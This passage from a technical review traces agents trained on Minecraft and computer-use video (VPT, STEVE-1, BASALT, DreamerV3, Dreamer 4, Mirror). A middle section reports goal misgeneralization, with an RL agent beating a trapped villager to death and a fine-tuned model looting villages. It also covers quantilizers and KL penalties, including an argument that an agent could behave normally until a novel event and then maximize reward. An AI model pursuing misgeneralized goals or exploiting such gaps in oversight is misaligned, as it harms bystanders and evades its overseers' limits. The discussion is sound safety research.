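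The team then gave it seven sentences and ran 1,000 five-minute episodes with each. With "I'm going to explore" or "I'm going to find water", the agent traveled significantly farther from its starting point. Sentences about dirt, wood and seeds made it collect more of the item named, and a sentence about digging also made it collect more dirt. But the team could not get it to gather flowers or hunt, and saw no convincing sign that "I'm going to make a house" led to any building. In a separate test, they opened a crafting window, supplied materials and named an item to make. Naming the item had no significant effect on what the agent made. When the sentence named a wooden pickaxe, the agent often made a stone one if it had the materials.

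The crafting result is what one would expect from a predictor, because during training the caption influences the policy only as far as it improves the prediction. Players make better tools in a fairly consistent order, so the materials on the screen already reveal most of what they will craft next. At the start of a game, a player might as easily dig as chop wood, so the caption adds more information. Baker and colleagues judged the steering too weak to be useful in practice.

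### STEVE-1 and goals chosen in hindsight

In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) combined the two 2022 projects by training VPT to reach goals expressed as MineCLIP embeddings. They took the goals from the recordings, using a method called hindsight relabeling, so no one had to describe them in words.

Suppose a player crosses a field and breaks a log after 12 seconds. The method runs the last 16 frames through MineCLIP and attaches the resulting embedding, as the goal, to all 240 steps of that stretch. The player may have been on the way to a cave, but the actions did lead to a broken log, so they are a valid example of how to get one. The method picks the end points at random and puts several goals into each recording, so that the policy also learns to switch between them. Training then minimizes the usual BC loss with the goal $z_t$ as an extra input:

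$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, z_1, \dots, z_t).$$

The recordings contained 54 million frames, or about a month of play. OpenAI's contractors produced 39 million of them, and VPT agents produced the rest.

Users, however, want to type instructions. MineCLIP can also embed sentences, but the policy had been trained only on embeddings of clips. Lifshitz and colleagues therefore trained a small second network to take a sentence's embedding and generate an embedding that a matching clip might have. To train it, they spent a few hours pairing 2,000 instructions with short clips by hand, and used GPT-3.5 to write 8,000 more instructions.

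The policy still tended to ignore its instructions, as VPT had with captions. Lifshitz and colleagues fixed this with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generators. They ran the policy with and without the goal and exaggerated the difference between the two sets of scores:

$$\text{score} = (1+\lambda)\, f(\text{with goal}) - \lambda\, f(\text{without goal}).$$

Suppose the choice is between digging and walking, and the policy digs with probability 0.2 without a goal and 0.4 when told to get dirt. Guidance with $\lambda = 1$ raises the probability of digging to 0.64, and $\lambda = 5$ raises it to 0.99. Values of $\lambda$ between 5 and 7 worked best, and with guidance the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood.

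With suitable instructions, STEVE-1 collected 3.3 times as much dirt, 4.4 times as much wood and 8.1 times as many seeds as Baker and colleagues had reported for the captioned VPT, in episodes half as long. Lifshitz and colleagues say that it robustly completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks. Eleven of the 13 were short, such as chopping a tree. The agent almost always failed at the other two, building a tower and making planks, when it received only the final goal. When a person split each task into two steps, collecting the material and then using it, the agent built a tower 50% of the time and made planks 70% of the time. At least one of these two tasks must be among the 12, so a success rate of 70% or lower was counted as robust. MineCLIP both supplied the goals and helped to grade the short tasks, so the counts of dirt, wood and seeds are better evidence.

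The fine-tuning cost $60 in computing, but it relied on the far more expensive training of VPT and MineCLIP. A version that started from random weights could collect dirt but couldn't find and chop down trees. Fine-tuning worked best when it started from a VPT model that had already been trained with RL. Lifshitz and colleagues attribute this to the amount of computation in that stage. *GROOT* reports that VPT lost most of its other skills during RL, but further training seems able to recover at least the simple ones.

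STEVE-1 falls between a predictor and an agent. It received no reward, and it predicts what a player would do shortly before a given clip. But more than a quarter of its training frames came from VPT agents acting in the game. If punching leaves had produced logs there, relabeling would have linked the two, and the policy would have shifted. Its training still did not favor quick or reliable ways of reaching a goal over whatever the recorded players happened to do.

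### People as judges: BASALT 2022

The MineRL organizers had meanwhile started BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost Lifelike Tasks), a contest for tasks that are hard to express as a reward. Entrants had to produce agents that could find a cave, make a waterfall and "photograph" it, build an animal pen in a village and fill it, and build a house in the village's style. In 2022 they could build on the VPT models, and the organizers provided recordings of people doing the tasks. AIcrowd's announcement, *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022*, offered $100,000 for human-level performance on at least three of the four tasks. Human-level meant that judges preferred the agent's play to a person's at least half the time.

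Sixty-three teams entered. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes how workers on Mechanical Turk watched pairs of videos and chose the player that had done the task better. The organizers kept 3,049 of these judgments and turned them into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking players from the results of matches. They rescaled the ratings for each task so that zero was the average of everyone rated, including two expert human players.

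| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| VPT with BC on the task recordings | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

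The winner was further behind the weaker human than the VPT baseline was ahead of random actions. These ratings come only from comparisons, so they don't show how often an agent finished a task. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, a dataset based on the contest, confirm that no agent had matched human performance after two years, and identify the two experts as members of their own team. The experts presumably knew exactly what the tasks required, but the gap is too large for this to matter much.

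GoUp's score for houses is weak evidence of what VPT had learned about building. The team used a fine-tuned VPT model to walk around, image detectors to find caves, animals and flat ground, and hand-written sequences of moves to put up pillars, walls and doors. UniTeam stayed closer to pure imitation. Its agent used VPT's internal representation to find the most similar moment in the human recordings, copied the actions that followed, and searched again when the two situations had become too different.

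Two other teams, KAIROS and KABasalt, tried to learn a reward from people's preferences between videos, the approach the contest was meant to encourage. They scored −0.36 and −0.38, slightly below the VPT baseline. This was a limited test of the approach, because the organizers allowed at most four days of training on one older GPU and ten hours of human feedback. According to Milani and colleagues, all of the 2022 agents could find their way around, and they differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. Pretraining on human play had given entrants an agent that could explore but not one that could carry out a building task to a person's satisfaction.

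### Unwanted habits and a villager under a tree

The BASALT rules prohibited agents from harming the village, including by taking its animals, damaging its houses or attacking villagers. But VPT's foundation model had learned from players to loot village chests, and Baker and colleagues observed that it raided villages more often after they fine-tuned it on house building. They warned that training on internet data could lead later models to copy inappropriate behavior.

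Jucys and colleagues found a different kind of failure when they put the RL-tuned agent in a scene designed to mislead it. They suspected that it recognized trees partly by the wrong features, as vision models often do. Villagers in brown clothes look somewhat like tree trunks, and the agent sometimes attacked those standing under leaves in a village. These villagers ran away and the agent stopped attacking, so the researchers held a villager in place with four invisible barrier blocks and put leaves and logs above its head. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

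Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation. A simpler description is that the agent was still trying to collect wood and mistook the villager for a tree trunk. There were real logs directly overhead, and in one recorded episode the agent hit the villager for about three seconds, then looked up to chop the logs.

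The experiment doesn't show whether the mistake came from the human videos or from RL, because it tested only a single trained agent and not the foundation model. RL may well have made the mistake worse, since by the end of training the agent often gave attacking a probability above 99.99% when it faced a tree, and nothing in its reward discouraged hitting a villager. Retraining with different random starting weights might produce an agent that behaves differently in this scene.

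Jucys and colleagues briefly tried to stop the agent from killing the villager by blocking any attack to which it gave a probability below 99%. The agent then left the villager alone, chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but got stuck trying to dig through grass because the threshold also blocked attacks it needed for its task.

### Could VPT serve as a quantilizer?

In a 2022 online discussion of VPT, one reader asked whether its approximation of human behavior could be used for experiments on quantilizers. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to agents that maximize a goal. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by how well they are expected to serve the goal, and picks at random from the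 top fraction. This is meant to be safer because a goal written by people will leave something out, and the highest-scoring actions may exploit the omission.

If $D(a)$ is the probability of an action under the original distribution and $q$ is the fraction kept, the quantilizer's probability satisfies

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

For VPT, an "action" could be a whole episode. A researcher could let the imitation-trained policy play many times, rank the episodes by the diamond-pickaxe reward, and choose one at random from the best 10%. If 1 in 1,000 of the policy's episodes included killing a villager, at most 1 in 100 of the quantilizer's would. This limit holds even if the reward includes no penalty for killing villagers.

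The ranking has to cover whole episodes. If the agent chose from the top 10% of actions at each of 12,000 steps, the permitted factor of ten could multiply at every step, making the limit meaningless. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but only for problems with a finite set of states. Listing the states would be impractical for Minecraft seen through a screen.

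Such an experiment would be feasible. Jucys and colleagues put one VPT episode at about 15 minutes of CPU time, so picking the best of 1,000 would take 250 CPU-hours. But it wouldn't produce a diamond pickaxe, because the early-game model made nothing beyond a crafting table before RL. Its best episodes would contain extra logs and tables. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, argues that, in general, a quantilizer becomes more capable than the model it samples from only by choosing outputs to which the model assigns lower probability, which also weakens the safety guarantee. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, raises the question of where a trustworthy distribution would come from. If the aim is to protect villages, it's doubtful that the play of people who post Minecraft videos would provide one.

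Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, had already tried the idea with human demonstrations in three simpler environments, where the agents received a flawed reward. In one, a simulated one-legged hopper earned points for leaning forward, when the real aim was to keep moving forward without falling. Carey built the quantilizers by BC on the highest-scoring demonstrations. They did better on the real aim than RL agents in all three environments, because the RL agents exploited the flaws in the reward. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopper, using the top 1% of demonstrations, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments. VPT would allow a test with a much wider range of human behavior.

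VPT's RL resembles quantilization in that it starts from human-like behavior and penalizes the agent for departing from it. But its KL penalty mainly discourages the agent from abandoning what people often do, and does little to stop it from taking up something people almost never do. Suppose the prior gives an action a probability of one in a million, and the new policy takes it half the time and halves the probability of every other action. The KL divergence is only about 0.7 in the direction VPT uses, but about 6.2 in the opposite direction, which language-model developers commonly use. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ could take the action at most once in 100,000 times.

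Baker and colleagues also gradually reduced the penalty, so the policy could eventually maximize the reward however far that took it from its original behavior. A quantilizer is meant to prevent this. The shrinking penalty preserved a human-like starting point and kept early exploration close to human play, but it did not limit how common a harmful behavior could eventually become.

A constant penalty in the other direction would be safer, but *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can also fail if the reference policy only predicts what trusted people would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor gives some probability to actions those people would never take, and RL can amplify that probability.

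Their proof uses an idealized predictor that considers every program that could produce human behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that fits the data, there is another that behaves identically until some new event happens and then maximizes the reward. If the second program is 20 bits longer, the predictor gives it about a millionth of the weight of the first. Data from before the event can't lower that share, because both programs have made the same predictions. An agent could wait for the event and then switch to maximizing reward, while keeping its total KL divergence from the predictor to at most 20 bits over its lifetime. More human data helps only very slowly, by making simple events that have never happened harder to find.

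Neural networks only approximate such a predictor. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with RL and found a milder version of the problem, which they describe as bad but not catastrophic. They suggest replacing the predictor with an imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure, though nobody yet has a practical way to build their version. VPT's policy can't ask for help, and has to choose an action 20 times a second even when the screen shows something no player in its videos encountered.

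## Whether human video is needed: DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4

Baker and colleagues called VPT's tasks "impossible to learn from scratch via reinforcement learning", based on one failed run. OpenAI softened this to "nearly impossible" in its announcement. Seven months later, in January 2023, DreamerV3 found diamonds in Minecraft without any human data.

That agent was DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* as a general RL algorithm that needs no retuning for each new problem. They ran it on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. *Nature* published the final version as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025).

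### Practice in imagination

DreamerV3 learns a world model, which predicts what an agent will see after an action, and then trains its policy on the model's predictions. The model keeps a memory $h_t$ of what has happened so far and a compact code $z_t$ for the current observation $x_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t).$$

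At each step, the model updates its memory with the last code and action, then predicts the next code, $\hat z_t$, before it receives the new image. Training brings this prediction closer to the code that the model computes after receiving the image. The model also learns to reconstruct the image from the memory and code, and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. If the agent is attacking a tree, for example, the model learns to predict that the block will break and that a log will bring a reward.

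The model can then run without the game. Starting from a moment in the agent's stored experience, the policy picks an action and the model predicts what follows, and this repeats for about 15 steps, or three-quarters of a second of play. A value function estimates the reward after that point, and the algorithm uses this estimate to reinforce actions much as VPT's algorithm did.

This approach learns much more from each hour of play than VPT's algorithm did. DreamerV3 trains on each recorded step 32 times on average, while VPT's algorithm used each piece of play to update its policy at most once. DreamerV3's world model also learns from every frame, even when the agent earns no reward. On a set of 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals from shaping the model's internal codes, and found that performance depended mostly on the signal from reconstructing observations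 rather than the one from reward. So even this example of RL from scratch relied heavily on self-supervised learning, the bulk of the cake in LeCun's analogy, although the data came from the agent's own play.

The team trained ten agents in Minecraft for 100 million steps each. At 20 steps a second, that is about 1,400 hours, or 58 days, of play. The paper gives about 100 days, which doesn't fit that rate. All ten agents found at least one diamond during training, but even at the end they found one in only 0.4% of episodes. Hafner told Scientific American (2025) that DreamerV3 needs around nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond. A full training run also took nine days on its single GPU, so he may have meant training time.

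Hafner and colleagues contrast DreamerV3's one GPU with the 720 that OpenAI used for nine days. Those 720 trained VPT's largest network, but a smaller one found the diamonds. Pretraining and RL for that smaller network together probably took around 50,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 210 on a newer chip for DreamerV3. DreamerV3 still used far less compute, but VPT's agent found diamonds almost 50 times as often, and in a harder version of the game.

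### Two versions of the diamond task

| | VPT with RL | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Target item | Diamond pickaxe | Diamond |
| Crafting | Through the game's menus, with mouse and keyboard | One action per item |
| Breaking blocks | Normal speed: 60 attack actions for a log | Accelerated |
| Inputs | Image of 128 × 128 pixels | Image of 64 × 64 pixels, inventory counts, item in hand, health, hunger and breath |
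| Episode | 10 minutes, continuing after death | Up to 30 minutes, ending at death |
| Reward | Different values for 15 items, some of them in bulk | 1 point for the first of each of 12 items, and 0.01 for each heart of health gained or lost |
| Play during RL | About 233,000 hours | About 1,400 hours |
| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% |

Faster block-breaking probably matters most at the start. A world model that learns from the agent's own play has no data on events the agent hasn't experienced, so the agent has to collect its first logs by chance. Hafner and colleagues adopted the faster setting from earlier work by several members of the VPT team. They explain that a policy that acts at random could not feasibly learn to hold a button for hundreds of steps in a row. Baker and colleagues make a similar argument about the 60 attacks.

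The scores of the other algorithms that Hafner and colleagues trained from scratch suggest how much the easier settings helped. Each item earned one point, so an agent's average score is roughly the number of different items it obtained per episode.

| Algorithm | Average score |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 9.1 |
| IMPALA | 7.1 |
| Rainbow | 6.3 |
| Proximal policy optimization | 5.1 |

Even proximal policy optimization, the basis of VPT's algorithm, obtained about five items in this version of the game, normally enough to reach a wooden pickaxe. Better tuning may explain part of why it did better than VPT's failed run, but the easier controls probably explain much of the gap between that run and DreamerV3. The world model mattered more near the end of the route, since none of the other three algorithms found a diamond in any run.

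DreamerV3 therefore refutes the broad claim that an agent needs human data to find a diamond. It also didn't need a curriculum of easier tasks, though it was still given 12 rewards for milestones along the way. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that RL from scratch gets almost nowhere with an ordinary mouse and keyboard, because it wasn't tested with those controls. The DreamerV3 paper gives a reason to expect trouble with them.

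World models have since become more efficient. *Embodied Graph* (2026) describes one that represents relations in the game world. It found diamonds within 5 million training steps, a twentieth of the number originally used for DreamerV3. DreamerV3, proximal policy optimization and Rainbow found none in the same number of steps.

### Dreamer 4: no practice in the game

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap, introduced Dreamer 4 in September 2025. The agent learns without acting in its environment, which matters for robots because they can't safely spend 58 days learning from their mistakes. It used the same kind of mouse and keyboard controls as VPT. Dreamer 4 trained on 2,541 hours of contractor recordings that OpenAI had released, and entered the game itself only for testing.

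Its training has three phases. In the first, one network learns to compress each frame into a compact code, and another learns to predict the next code from the earlier codes and actions. The second network learns by removing noise. If $z_1$ is the true code of a frame and $z_0$ is random noise, the network receives the mixture

$$\tilde z = (1-\tau)\, z_0 + \tau z_1$$

and has to recover $z_1$. With $\tau = 0$ it receives pure noise and must predict the frame entirely from what came before. Image and video generators often need 64 or more passes to turn noise into a clean result. Dreamer 4 learns to take larger steps and needs four, so it can generate Minecraft in real time on one GPU.

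To test how well Dreamer 4's world model had learned the game, a person played inside it with a mouse and keyboard, attempting 16 tasks such as digging a pit, placing torches and riding a boat. The player completed 14 tasks, compared with five in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft world model. Oasis did worse partly because it filled in large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. An agent trained in such a model might learn to expect the same in the real game. Dreamer 4's model still has flaws that matter for crafting. Its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes blur or change.

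In the second phase, the network learns to predict the player's actions and rewards for 20 short tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace. The recordings came with a list of game events, which the researchers used to identify when a player had completed each task. This phase is behavioral cloning with a task label as an extra input.

RL comes last. The agent starts from a moment in the recordings and acts inside the world model, which also predicts its rewards. Let $D^+$ be the imagined steps that turned out at least as well as the value function expected, and $D^-$ the steps that turned out worse. Training minimizes

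$$\frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{D^+ \cup\, D^-} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $s$ is the imagined situation, $N$ is the total number of steps, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.3$. The first term makes disappointing actions less probable, and the second makes successful ones more probable. It makes no difference how large the surprise was, so a task with big rewards can't drown out the others.

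The last term is a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to $\pi_0$, a frozen copy of the policy from the second phase. The KL divergence is taken in the opposite direction from VPT's, so the penalty mainly discourages actions that people almost never take. This suits an agent that practices in imagination, because the world model is likely to be least reliable where the recordings contain few examples, and without the penalty the policy could learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

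### What the offline agents achieved

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of one hour each. The agent started every episode in a new world with no items. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained each item.

| Agent | Stick | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT early-game model, BC only | 52.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
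| BC from scratch, no task labels | 62.4 | 33.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BC from scratch, with task labels | 95.0 | 86.5 | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| BC starting from Gemma 3 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| BC starting from the world model | 98.9 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 (the same, plus RL in imagination) | 98.7 | 96.6 | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to find diamonds after learning purely from recordings, though it did so in only seven of the 1,000 episodes. RL made it faster as well as more reliable. When it succeeded in making an iron pickaxe, it took 13.3 minutes on average, compared with 17.0 before RL.

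The iron pickaxe rates also show how much pretraining contributed. With task labels, BC from scratch reached 0.6%. Starting from the pretrained world model raised this to 16.9%, and RL then raised it to 29.0%. Pretraining on video added slightly more percentage points than RL did, and without it RL would have started with an agent that almost never succeeded. The comparison with BC from scratch isn't perfect, because the world model saw all of the contractor recordings, while the agent trained from scratch saw only the parts that completed one of the 20 tasks. Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images with far more data and computation, was a less useful starting point than the world model, which had learned to predict Minecraft video.

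During the test, most of these agents also received a fixed list of 25 instructions, from "mine 10 logs" to "mine diamonds", which VPT's agents didn't have. Like VPT's reward, the list encoded the researchers' knowledge of the route to diamonds. For an agent that started from the world model and learned by BC, removing the task labels and instructions lowered success at making an iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 0.1%.

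The VPT agent in this table is the one trained only by imitation. VPT's RL-tuned agent made iron pickaxes and found diamonds far more often in 10 minutes than Dreamer 4 did in an hour, but only after long practice in the game. Dreamer 4's results show how far an agent can get without that practice.

The Dreamer 4 team also didn't test VPT's strongest imitator, the policy fine-tuned on house building. The early-game model they did test may have done unusually badly in this evaluation. It made a crafting table in 4.7% of hour-long episodes, whereas Baker and colleagues' figures imply about one table every two hours. Both can be true only if it averaged about ten tables in the episodes where it made any. A policy that repeats itself could do that, but the two test setups may have differed.

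### Did web video help at all?

Baker and colleagues concluded that researchers should use contractor recordings to train an IDM to label web video, instead of cloning the contractors directly. Dreamer 4's experiments seem to contradict this. The agent trained from scratch to clone contractors, without task labels, made a wooden pickaxe in a third of episodes. VPT's early-game model never made one, although it had learned from far more video.

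The Dreamer 4 paper says VPT used 100 times as much data as the contractor dataset, but this is too high. It counts 270,000 hours of labeled web video, which is the amount Baker and colleagues found before filtering. They labeled and trained on about 70,000 hours, or 28 times the contractor dataset.

Even with the smaller ratio, the result still challenges VPT's claim of data efficiency. But it doesn't isolate the value of web video, because the two agents differed in several other ways. The Dreamer 4 team used a newer network design, gave the agent images of 640 by 360 pixels and trained it to predict several future actions at a time. They also kept only the parts of the recordings where players completed a useful task. VPT's house-building recordings had already shown that this kind of selection can have a powerful effect.

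The pattern of successes fits this explanation. VPT's early-game model collected a log in 84% of episodes, compared with 71% for the contractor clone, but it made a crafting table in only 4.7%, compared with the clone's 64%. VPT had learned from web video to find and chop trees quite well, but it had apparently learned much less about what to do with the wood, which the selected contractor clips showed repeatedly.

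Baker and colleagues compared different amounts of data using one method, and the web video helped that method. The later result shows that better methods and well-chosen recordings can outweigh much more video with guessed labels. To find out whether the web video would still help, someone would have to train the newer agent on it too, with the same selection of useful clips.

### A hundred hours of actions

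Dreamer 4 tested whether its world model could learn from video without recorded actions. The model was trained on all 2,541 hours of contractor video, but with the actions for only part of it. It then had to predict the next 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, given the player's actions. Having every action in training improves these predictions, and the table shows how much of that improvement the model achieved with only some of them. Image accuracy is measured by PSNR, which compares individual pixels, and SSIM, which compares local structure.

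| Hours with actions | Pixel accuracy | Structural accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |
| 2,541 | 100% | 100% |

In another test, the model received actions only for the Overworld, where players start. It still achieved 76% to 80% of the improvement in the Nether and the End, which look completely different and which it had seen only in unlabeled video. What the model learned about the effects of the mouse and keys seems to transfer easily to different scenery.

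Like Dreamer 4's model, VPT's IDM needed only about 100 hours of labeled play to learn Minecraft's controls. But VPT's experiment measured what a policy could craft, while Dreamer 4's measured only the accuracy of predicted images. Dreamer 4 didn't train an agent in the model that had only 100 hours of actions. All of its video also came from the contractors' recordings, which lack the logos and varied graphics of YouTube videos.

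Dreamer's developers now see internet video as part of their own approach. DreamerV3 started from random weights, but its 2023 paper suggested using internet videos to teach later agents about the world. Dreamer 4 first learned from recordings of human play, and its paper lists pretraining on general internet video among the next steps.

### Mirror: learning the controls by following a video

An agent with far more video behind it overtook Dreamer 4 in October 2026. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, introduced Mirror, which first generates a short video of what should happen next and then uses an IDM to choose actions that would make it happen. This reverses the usual order, in which a policy chooses an action and a world model predicts the result. The two orders are ways of factoring the same probability:

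$$p(o_{t+1}, a_t \mid o_{\le t}) = p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t})\; p(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, o_{t+1}) = \pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t})\; p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t}, a_t).$$

In Mirror's version, the middle one, the first factor is the video planner. Only the IDM needs recorded actions, so the planner can learn both how the game works and what players do from ordinary video.

Ryu and colleagues built Mirror's planner from Cosmos3, a 14-billion-parameter NVIDIA video model pretrained on internet video, and trained it further on about 2,900 hours of VPT's contractor footage. With an IDM trained on the contractors' real actions, Mirror found diamonds in seven of 128 hour-long episodes (5.5%), as many as Dreamer 4 found in 1,000 episodes. Ryu and colleagues credit the way Mirror divides the work, but its network is also seven times the size of Dreamer 4's and was pretrained on internet video, and the experiment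 doesn't separate the effects of these advantages.

A second version of Mirror learned the controls without any recorded key presses. Its IDM started with random weights, so at first the agent failed to follow the planner's videos. After each attempt, the IDM trained on what had happened, which was a valid example of an action and its result even when it didn't match the plan. The researchers also added random noise to the actions. If the plan showed a block breaking and the agent didn't know how to break it, the planner kept proposing the same event until the agent happened on the right action, which the IDM could then learn.

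This is close to BCO(α), but Mirror's planner guides the agent toward situations it would rarely reach by exploring on its own. After about 140 hours of play, Mirror made a stone pickaxe in 72.7% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 15.6%, with full mouse and keyboard controls and no reward. DreamerV3 made an iron pickaxe in 1.7% of episodes after the same amount of play, even though it had rewards and easier controls.

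Mirror still relied on some of the researchers' own knowledge. Its planner couldn't manage the whole route alone, so a hand-written program read the agent's inventory and set the planner's next item to pursue, doing part of the job of VPT's reward list. The planner also learned everything about playing Minecraft from human video, so Mirror still needed recordings of people playing, even though it didn't need their recorded actions.

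Ryu and colleagues also tested Mirror on the four BASALT tasks, after fine-tuning its planner on videos of people doing them. With five hours of practice for its IDM and no recorded actions, Mirror found a cave in 82% of trials and made a waterfall in 36%, compared with 27% and 0% for VPT fine-tuned by BC. Like VPT, it never completed an animal pen or a village house. These are rough estimates because, judging by the percentages, each task probably had only 11 trials.

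The version without recorded actions also never found a diamond. To see why, the researchers replaced its planner with VPT's RL-tuned agent playing in a copy of the game. Mirror saw that agent's images but not its actions, and began to find diamonds after about 80 hours of play. Mirror could therefore learn the controls well enough, and the video planner had been limiting it. Ryu and colleagues point out that the planner's training footage contains only a few hours of each later stage of the diamond route, and that an unskilled agent often gets into situations that people rarely film.

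More video might supply those missing examples. According to Ryu and colleagues, Pantograph trained its 2026 Minecraft agent, Pan-4B, on 500,000 hours of internet video, about seven times as much as VPT used, and then on 2,000 hours of recorded actions.

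## Whether the method worked outside Minecraft

Baker and colleagues believed that VPT was a general method for any domain with plenty of unlabeled video, and they suggested trying it next on computer use. Between October 2025 and February 2026, five projects published agents that learned in a broadly similar way. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) taught models to operate computers from YouTube tutorials. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* introduced FDM-1, which learned computer use from a far larger collection of screen recordings. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy on more than 1,000 video games, and *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used PC games to prepare a model for controlling robots.

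The table gives the main facts about each. OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 tasks on a desktop computer.

| System | Source of the action labels | Video labeled | Main result | RL afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAgentTrek | Models trained on logged computer use (154 hours for the one that finds actions) | 39,000 tutorials; 7,377 hours remained after filtering | OSWorld success rose from 9.3% to 15.8% | None reported |
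| Watch and Learn | IDM trained on 600,000 actions by an automated web browser | 53,125 tutorials | OSWorld success rose from 1.9% to 13.0% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.1% for another | Left for later |
| FDM-1 | IDM trained on 40,000 hours of contractor recordings | 11 million hours, of which the model trained on a portion | Inferred labels beat contractor data for mouse control, but not for typing | None reported |
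| NitroGen | Read from controllers displayed on the screen | 71,000 hours, cut to 40,000 | Up to 52% relative improvement on a new game | Left for later |
| D2E | IDM trained on about 260 hours of recorded PC gaming | 1,055 hours | Robot navigation rose from 75.3% to 83.3%, but manipulation fell from 96.6% to 92.2% | None reported |

VPT's imitation stage therefore carried over to other domains, though the results ranged from large gains to losses. None of these projects tested the RL stage, so they don't show whether their behavioral priors would help RL with a hard task on a computer or a robot, as VPT's did in Minecraft.

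### Clicks, shortcuts and typing

Computer use seems well suited to an IDM. If a "K" appears in a text box, the user almost certainly pressed K. But some actions leave little trace on the screen. Copying text changes nothing visible until the user pastes it, perhaps a minute later, so an IDM that compares neighboring frames would miss the copy command.

Lu and colleagues divided the labeling between two models. The first detects when each action happened in a tutorial and classifies it as a click, a drag, a scroll, a key press or typing. The second predicts from each detected segment where the click landed or what the user typed. On recordings held back from training, the first model found 80% of scrolls and 76% of clicks, but only 8% of key presses that didn't enter text. Human reviewers checked 500 of the second model's predictions on unfamiliar tutorials and accepted 66%. The first model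 found about 70% of the actions in such tutorials, so if the two kinds of error are independent, the pipeline labeled a little under half of all actions correctly.

Even these labels were useful. Lu and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba pretrained on text and images, which solved 4.5% of OSWorld tasks. Fine-tuning it on recordings made by people raised this to 9.3%. Training it on the tutorials before this fine-tuning raised success to 14.1%, and to 15.8% when the model could take 50 steps per task instead of 20. The version without tutorials gained nothing from the extra steps. With half of the tutorial data, success was 13.3%, so the second half still helped, but less than the first.

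The videos may not be the only reason for this. Before training, Lu and colleagues had GPT-5 write a short explanation of each step's purpose, such as typing a query to bring up results. The agent learned to produce these explanations along with the actions, so it also learned from GPT-5.

*Watch and Learn* offers some evidence on how much such explanations matter. Song and colleagues showed labeled tutorials to general-purpose models as worked examples, without training the models on them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 19.0% of OSWorld tasks without examples, 18.4% with screenshots alone, 20.1% with screenshots and actions, and 22.0% when written reasoning was added as well. For OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, the reasoning also added at least as much as the actions did.

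The same project has the cleanest test of label quality. Its IDM infers the action taken between two consecutive screens. The training data came from a program that clicked and typed on live web pages, recording the screen before and after each action. This is closer to Torabi and colleagues' method, in which the agent generates its own labeled data, than to VPT's use of paid players. On held-out web pages, the IDM got 91.7% of actions right, including the position of the click or the text typed, compared with 72.3% for TongUI, an existing labeling method.

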